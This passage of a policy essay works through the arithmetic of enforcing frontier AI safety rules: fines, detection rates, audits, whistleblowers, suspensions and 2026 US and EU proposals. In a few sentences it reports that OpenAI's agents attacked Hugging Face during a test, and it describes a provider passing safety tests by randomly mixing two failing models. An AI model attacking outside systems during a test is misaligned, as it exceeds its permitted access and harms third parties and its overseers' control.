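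Enforcers also make mistakes. If they fine 5% of the developers that did run the test, a compliant developer faces an expected penalty of $75 million. The detection probability then has to reach 25%, because the incentive to comply depends on how much more likely a violator is to be fined than a compliant developer. The required detection probability is g/F + w, where g is the gain from not complying, F is the fine and w is the share of compliant firms that the enforcer wrongly punishes.

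The gain may also grow. Suppose it doubles every year as competition intensifies, while turnover stays the same:

| Year | Gain from skipping the test | Detection needed | Detection needed with 5% wrongful fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | $600 million | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | $1.2 billion | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | $2.4 billion | Impossible | Impossible |

In the fourth year the gain exceeds the fine, so the developer would skip the test even if it were certain to be fined. If turnover doubled too, the chance of a fine needed to deter the developer would stay at 20%. But turnover measures past sales, while the value of a head start depends on what the developer expects to earn later. A fine of five times the gain would also keep the needed chance at 20%, but the enforcer would have to prove in court what a six-week head start was worth.

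A regulator that can judge a model only by its answers may be unable to keep out every non-compliant provider without also losing compliant ones. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, proved that this is possible only if any mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. A checklist of tests can fail this condition. Suppose a model must score at least 60% on each of two safety tests. One model scores 100% and 40%, and another scores 40% and 100%, so both fail. A company that sends each query to one of them at random averages 70% on both tests and passes. Raising the pass mark above 70% would stop this, but it would also exclude a compliant model that scores 70% on each test.

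### A stable rate of dangerous violations

Suppose ten developers are subject to the testing rule, each has a 5% chance of breaking it in any year, and each violation has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The yearly chance of a disaster is about 10 × 5% × 1% = 0.5%. If the violation rate stays the same for a decade, the chance over that period is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or nearly 5%. The enforcer would see about five violations in the decade, most likely with no disaster, and could easily conclude that its policy was working.

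If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, each violation causes $10 billion in expected harm for a gain of $300 million. Regulators following even Polinsky and Shavell's cheapest policy would therefore try to prevent nearly all such violations.

Suppose a government will accept a 0.01% chance of disaster per year. With ten developers, each developer's violation rate then has to be at most 0.1% per year, or one violation per century across all ten. No enforcer could confirm from its own records that it had achieved this. After ten years without a violation, the true rate could still plausibly be 3%, which is thirty times too high.

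Lawsuits after a disaster would not solve the problem either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI companies need both liability and regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The example supports this view. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and a disaster would bankrupt it. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1%, it expects to lose $5 billion by skipping the test, so it runs the test. If it puts the chance at 0.05%, it expects to lose only $250 million, so it skips the test. Whether liability deters the developer therefore depends on its own estimate of the risk, and a developer that skips tests has little basis for making one.

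### What to tolerate and what to prevent

An enforcer that tolerates a breach accepts the harm the breach does before someone corrects it. This is reasonable if the harm is minor and later compliance can undo most of it. The breach should also be visible, because the enforcer has to notice when violations start to spread. The treaty cases suggest that the breach also must not make later enforcement harder.

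| Breach | Minor? | Reversible? | Visible? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late training summary | Yes | Mostly | Yes | A deadline, then a fine |
| Late report of a near miss | Often | Partly | Rarely | Leniency for late reports, heavy fines for concealment |
| A few hundred smuggled chips | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Checks on dealers and data centres |
| Weak protection of a dangerous model's weights | No | No | No | Inspection before training |
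| Skipped test of a dangerous model | No | No | No | Approval before use or release |

Prior approval makes violations much easier to detect, because outsiders can see when a developer releases a model without a certificate but not when it skips a test. Detection is then almost certain, so a fine of a little over $300 million is enough to deter violations. The main cost is delay. At $50 million a week, a two-week queue costs a developer $100 million per release.

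An approval system also needs enough staff to complete evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Suppose ten developers release four models each per year and the center can evaluate 30. Ten models would then be released without a completed evaluation, and a developer with a questionable model could submit it in the busiest month to make a missed deadline more likely. Prohibiting release until the evaluation is complete would prevent this, but the agency's delays would then hold up releases.

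A rule that applies at release also comes too late for some dangers. Thieves can steal a model's weights before release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. For the most dangerous models, approval would have to start before training or internal use.

A deposit is a milder alternative. Singh and colleagues analyse licences with an entry fee that only compliant providers can expect to earn back. Suppose a developer loses its deposit if its model fails an independent test, and that 90% of models built without the required safety work fail, compared with 5% of sound models. A deposit of about $353 million would then cancel out a $300 million gain from skipping the work. But many start-ups could not raise that much, and forfeiting the money would not reverse a disaster.

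### Raising the chance of detection

The detection probability is the share of developers that the enforcer inspects multiplied by the share of violations that an inspection finds. Suppose an agency has the budget for either a brief inspection of all ten developers or a thorough inspection of four. If brief inspections find 10% of skipped tests and thorough ones find 80%, the detection probabilities are 10% and 32%, and only the thorough inspections meet the 25% requirement. If brief inspections found 40%, they would be the better choice.

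Thorough inspections are probably the better choice for AI rules, because there are few developers and their violations are hard to find. In the laboratory, too, only thorough inspections worked. But their effect soon faded, which is a concern because a developer may release several models between yearly inspections. Thorough inspections also expose more trade secrets. A sensible compromise is to check every developer's records briefly and examine a few randomly chosen models in depth, without notice.

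Independent auditors can add expertise that the agency lacks, but they may do poor work if the government pays them only for the violations they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which auditors choose whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to work safely. The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million more than a cursory one. A company that sees that its auditor will be thorough complies, so the auditor finds no violations, is paid nothing, and ends up $2 million worse off than if it had done a cursory audit. Auditors therefore do cursory audits, and companies violate the rules.

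Bova et al. recommend paying auditors every time unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. Suppose the fee is $5 million and half of all missed violations later come to light. A cursory auditor saves $2 million but expects to lose $2.5 million, so it is better off being thorough. This works only if the government rechecks enough audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Bova et al. also found that the benefits were weaker with about ten AI companies than with 50, which is a concern because there are even fewer frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that with roughly five leading laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

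Whistleblowers may be the cheapest way to raise detection. Suppose ten employees know that the developer skipped the test, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, which would meet the requirement if the enforcer could prove every case. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 10%. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so the agency needs staff to check them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but left whistleblower protection off their list of minimum demands. That looks like a mistake, because employees see much more of a company's work than auditors do.

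### Using limited staff

Targeting inspections at past violators had large estimated benefits among American industrial plants, but it is risky with ten developers. Suppose the agency has just enough staff to detect 25% of violations at each developer. If detection is proportional to effort, raising the rate to 80% for two past violators lowers it to about 11% for each of the other eight. Each of those eight would then gain $300 million by skipping the test, while adding only $94 million to its expected penalty. The threat of closer inspection would make up the difference only if moving to the watched group cost a developer $3.3 billion. An agency should therefore add inspections for past violators without reducing them for other developers.

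An agency also needs reserve capacity in case many developers violate at once. If all ten skipped the test in the same year, the agency would have to prove three cases to keep the chance of punishment above 25%. If the gain from skipping had doubled to $600 million, it would have to prove five. An agency can afford enough reserve staff to cover ten developers, though it could not do so for thousands of firms. Reserve staff look idle in quiet years, which makes them an obvious target for budget cuts. They could carry out random inspections in those years, which would also show developers that the agency still functions.

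An agency that can handle only one case a year can still deter more than one developer by announcing which violations it will pursue first. It should probably rank violations by danger, with untested releases of the most capable models first and training summaries that lack detail last. Ranking companies by name would look like favouritism, especially if a European agency put an American company at the top. Developers can also learn from any such list which violations are fairly unlikely to be punished, and the list does little about breaches that the agency cannot see.

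### Suspension and leniency

Suspending a product can deter more reliably than a fine. If each week on the market is worth $50 million, a 30-week suspension costs the developer $1.5 billion, the same as the maximum EU fine. When competition doubles the value of a week, it also doubles the cost of the suspension, so the required detection probability stays at 25% in every row of the first table.

Suspending a model also hurts its customers. If hospitals and banks depended on the model, a regulator might be reluctant to suspend it. A wrongful suspension would also do more damage than a wrongful fine, because the regulator can refund a fine. Threats of shorter suspensions for new products are more believable. Nobody can suspend a model whose weights are already public.

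Some proposals treat suspension as an emergency measure instead of a penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act, from two members of the House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Representative Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). It would also require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. An emergency order could limit the harm from a violation, but the power to issue one would deter violations only if developers expected the department to use it.

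Leniency for self-reporting can reveal violations that inspectors would miss. The reduced fine has to be low enough to make reporting worthwhile but high enough that a developer cannot profit by skipping the test and then confessing. Suppose the full fine is $1.5 billion and the detection rate is 40%. A developer that stays silent then expects to pay $600 million, so the reduced fine has to be lower than that. It also has to exceed $375 million, which is the $300 million gain from skipping the test plus the $75 million that compliant developers expect to lose through mistakes. At a detection rate of 25%, both limits are $375 million and no reduced fine works. Leniency therefore works only alongside good detection.

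An agency can be more lenient about accidents, because the developer gained nothing from them, but it is hard to tell an accident from a violation that went wrong. Developers sometimes disclose incidents without a promise of leniency. For example, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack (LawAI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence.

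### Signs of drift

When an enforcer oversees only ten developers, it can learn more from other figures than from the violation rate, but a worrying change in any of those figures may also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The backlog grows and open cases get older | Violations are outrunning the staff | One case is unusually large |
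| Developers that paid a fine violate again | They treat fines as a business cost | Inspectors are watching them more closely |
| Self-reports fall | Developers hide incidents or stop looking for them | There are fewer incidents |
| Outsiders reveal more of the known incidents | Developers report less | Researchers are looking harder |
| Developers loosen their own frameworks | Standards are falling | The old wording was impractical |

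Comparing self-reports with all known incidents helps to separate these explanations. If developers report 8 of 10 known incidents in one year and 8 of 16 in the next, the number of self-reports hasn't changed, but their share has fallen from 80% to 50%. Small numbers also vary by chance. If developers report 8 incidents a year on average, they will report 4 or fewer in about one year in ten even when nothing has changed. An agency could therefore decide in advance to call in its reserve staff when two or three signs worsen together.

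These signs would give little warning in the example where the gain from breaking the rule doubles each year. Nobody breaks the rule until the gain exceeds the expected penalty, and then everyone has a reason to break it at the same time. The agency should therefore also estimate each year what a week's head start is worth and compare that with the penalties it can realistically impose.

### The proposals of 2026

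In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for an AI safety board in the US Department of Commerce. Developers would have to share new models with the government before release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The penalty would be up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

Several other proposals use daily fines. Warner's separate Secure A.I. Development Act would give the National Security Agency access to models at least 21 days before release. Its fine would be at least $100,000 a day while the model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would charge up to $1 million a day and require checks by licensed auditors twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft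 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose text is on Congress.wiki, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and forbids deploying an advanced system without complying.

Suppose the developer in the example violates one of these rules for six weeks and the government is certain to catch it:

| Rule or proposal | Penalty after six weeks | Days until the penalty reaches $300 million |
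|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | At most $1 million | Never |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $4.2 million | At most 3,000 |
| Schatz-Warner bill | At most $10.5 million | At least 1,200 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | At most $42 million | At least 300 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $42 million | At most 300 |
| EU AI Act | At most $1.5 billion | Does not depend on days |

The Schatz-Warner fine would take more than three years to match the $300 million gain, and a court would have to count 29 separate violations for it to do so within six weeks. Daily fines suit breaches that continue until the company acts, such as refusing to hand over documents. They are a weak deterrent to skipping a test, because the developer already has its head start by the time the total becomes large. The duty to share models is more promising than the fine because a missing submission is easy to notice.

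The outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies more on access and prevention. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), governments could block dangerous releases and even internal training, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access". If these evaluators raised detection from 10% to 80%, and the rate of wrongful fines was 5%, the fine needed to deter a skipped test would fall from $6 billion to $400 million. The power to block a release could remove the gain from skipping the test altogether. By this arithmetic, the outline is the strongest of the proposals, provided that the evaluators can report freely and someone acts on their reports.

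Amodei also wants developers to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait but proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). If each week saved is worth $50 million, skipping the legal wait would be worth about $430 million to $640 million. With the EU's maximum fine and a 5% chance of wrongly fining a compliant developer, the chance of detecting a violation would have to reach 34% to 48% to deter skipping. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally, so enforcing the wait would depend heavily on the evaluators. The wait would also give them more time to find problems.

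US export enforcers have asked to grow from 299 to 669 positions, which would address a different weakness, their shortage of staff. If detection were now 10% and limited only by staff numbers, the increase would raise it to about 22%. Deterring a smuggler takes a detection rate of 25% to 50%, so the extra staff would help but probably not be enough.

None of the American bills has become law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that Congress passed, even though Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

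### Cost, capture and smaller firms

Suppose prior approval costs each of ten developers $100 million a year in delays and the agency costs $300 million, for a total of $1.3 billion. With a $1 trillion disaster and the earlier violation rate, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, so the policy pays for itself if it prevents about a quarter of that harm. But if the chance of disaster per violation is 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected harm is only $50 million a year, and the policy costs far more than it saves. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. In Bova et al.'s model, auditing can likewise slow companies down needlessly if the risks are low. The best answer is to require approval only for the most capable models and to revise that limit as evidence accumulates.

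Auditing also puts companies' secrets at risk. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that a bill requiring licensed auditors could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that going without these auditors would be riskier. Confidentiality duties and limits on where auditors may work next would reduce the risk to secrets but make auditors harder to recruit.

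An enforcer can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A leading company does stand to gain from rules that slow its rivals. That is a reason to examine who writes the rules and who appoints the evaluators, but it does not make outside inspection less useful.

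Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly independent audit and send the redacted results to the federal government and participating states (Representative Trahan's office, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says Congress's audit agency would report annually on whether the auditors were still independent. It also notes that three of the four triggers for reporting an incident require no actual harm, so the bill would cover near misses that SB 53 leaves out.

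Keeping several enforcers also makes regulatory capture harder. If a federal agency has a 15% chance of punishing a violation and a state independently has a 12% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 25%. More enforcers would also mean more wrongful penalties and more rules for developers to follow. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft Senate bill would also override state AI laws. Overriding state laws would improve enforcement only if the federal agency were considerably better than the states it replaced.

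Any fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller firms. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of revenue for a firm that earns $50 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. The FRONTIER Act's duties therefore depend on a developer's size, as Capitol Releases explains. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026).

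These limits protect start-ups, but a small company with an efficient training method could build a dangerous model without reaching them. A bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) instead defines a frontier model by whether it performs well at tasks that threaten security or public health. This definition is closer to the danger, but a developer may not know whether the rule applies until it has tested the model. The government could offer small developers a free initial test and impose the full duties only on those whose models turn out to be dangerous.
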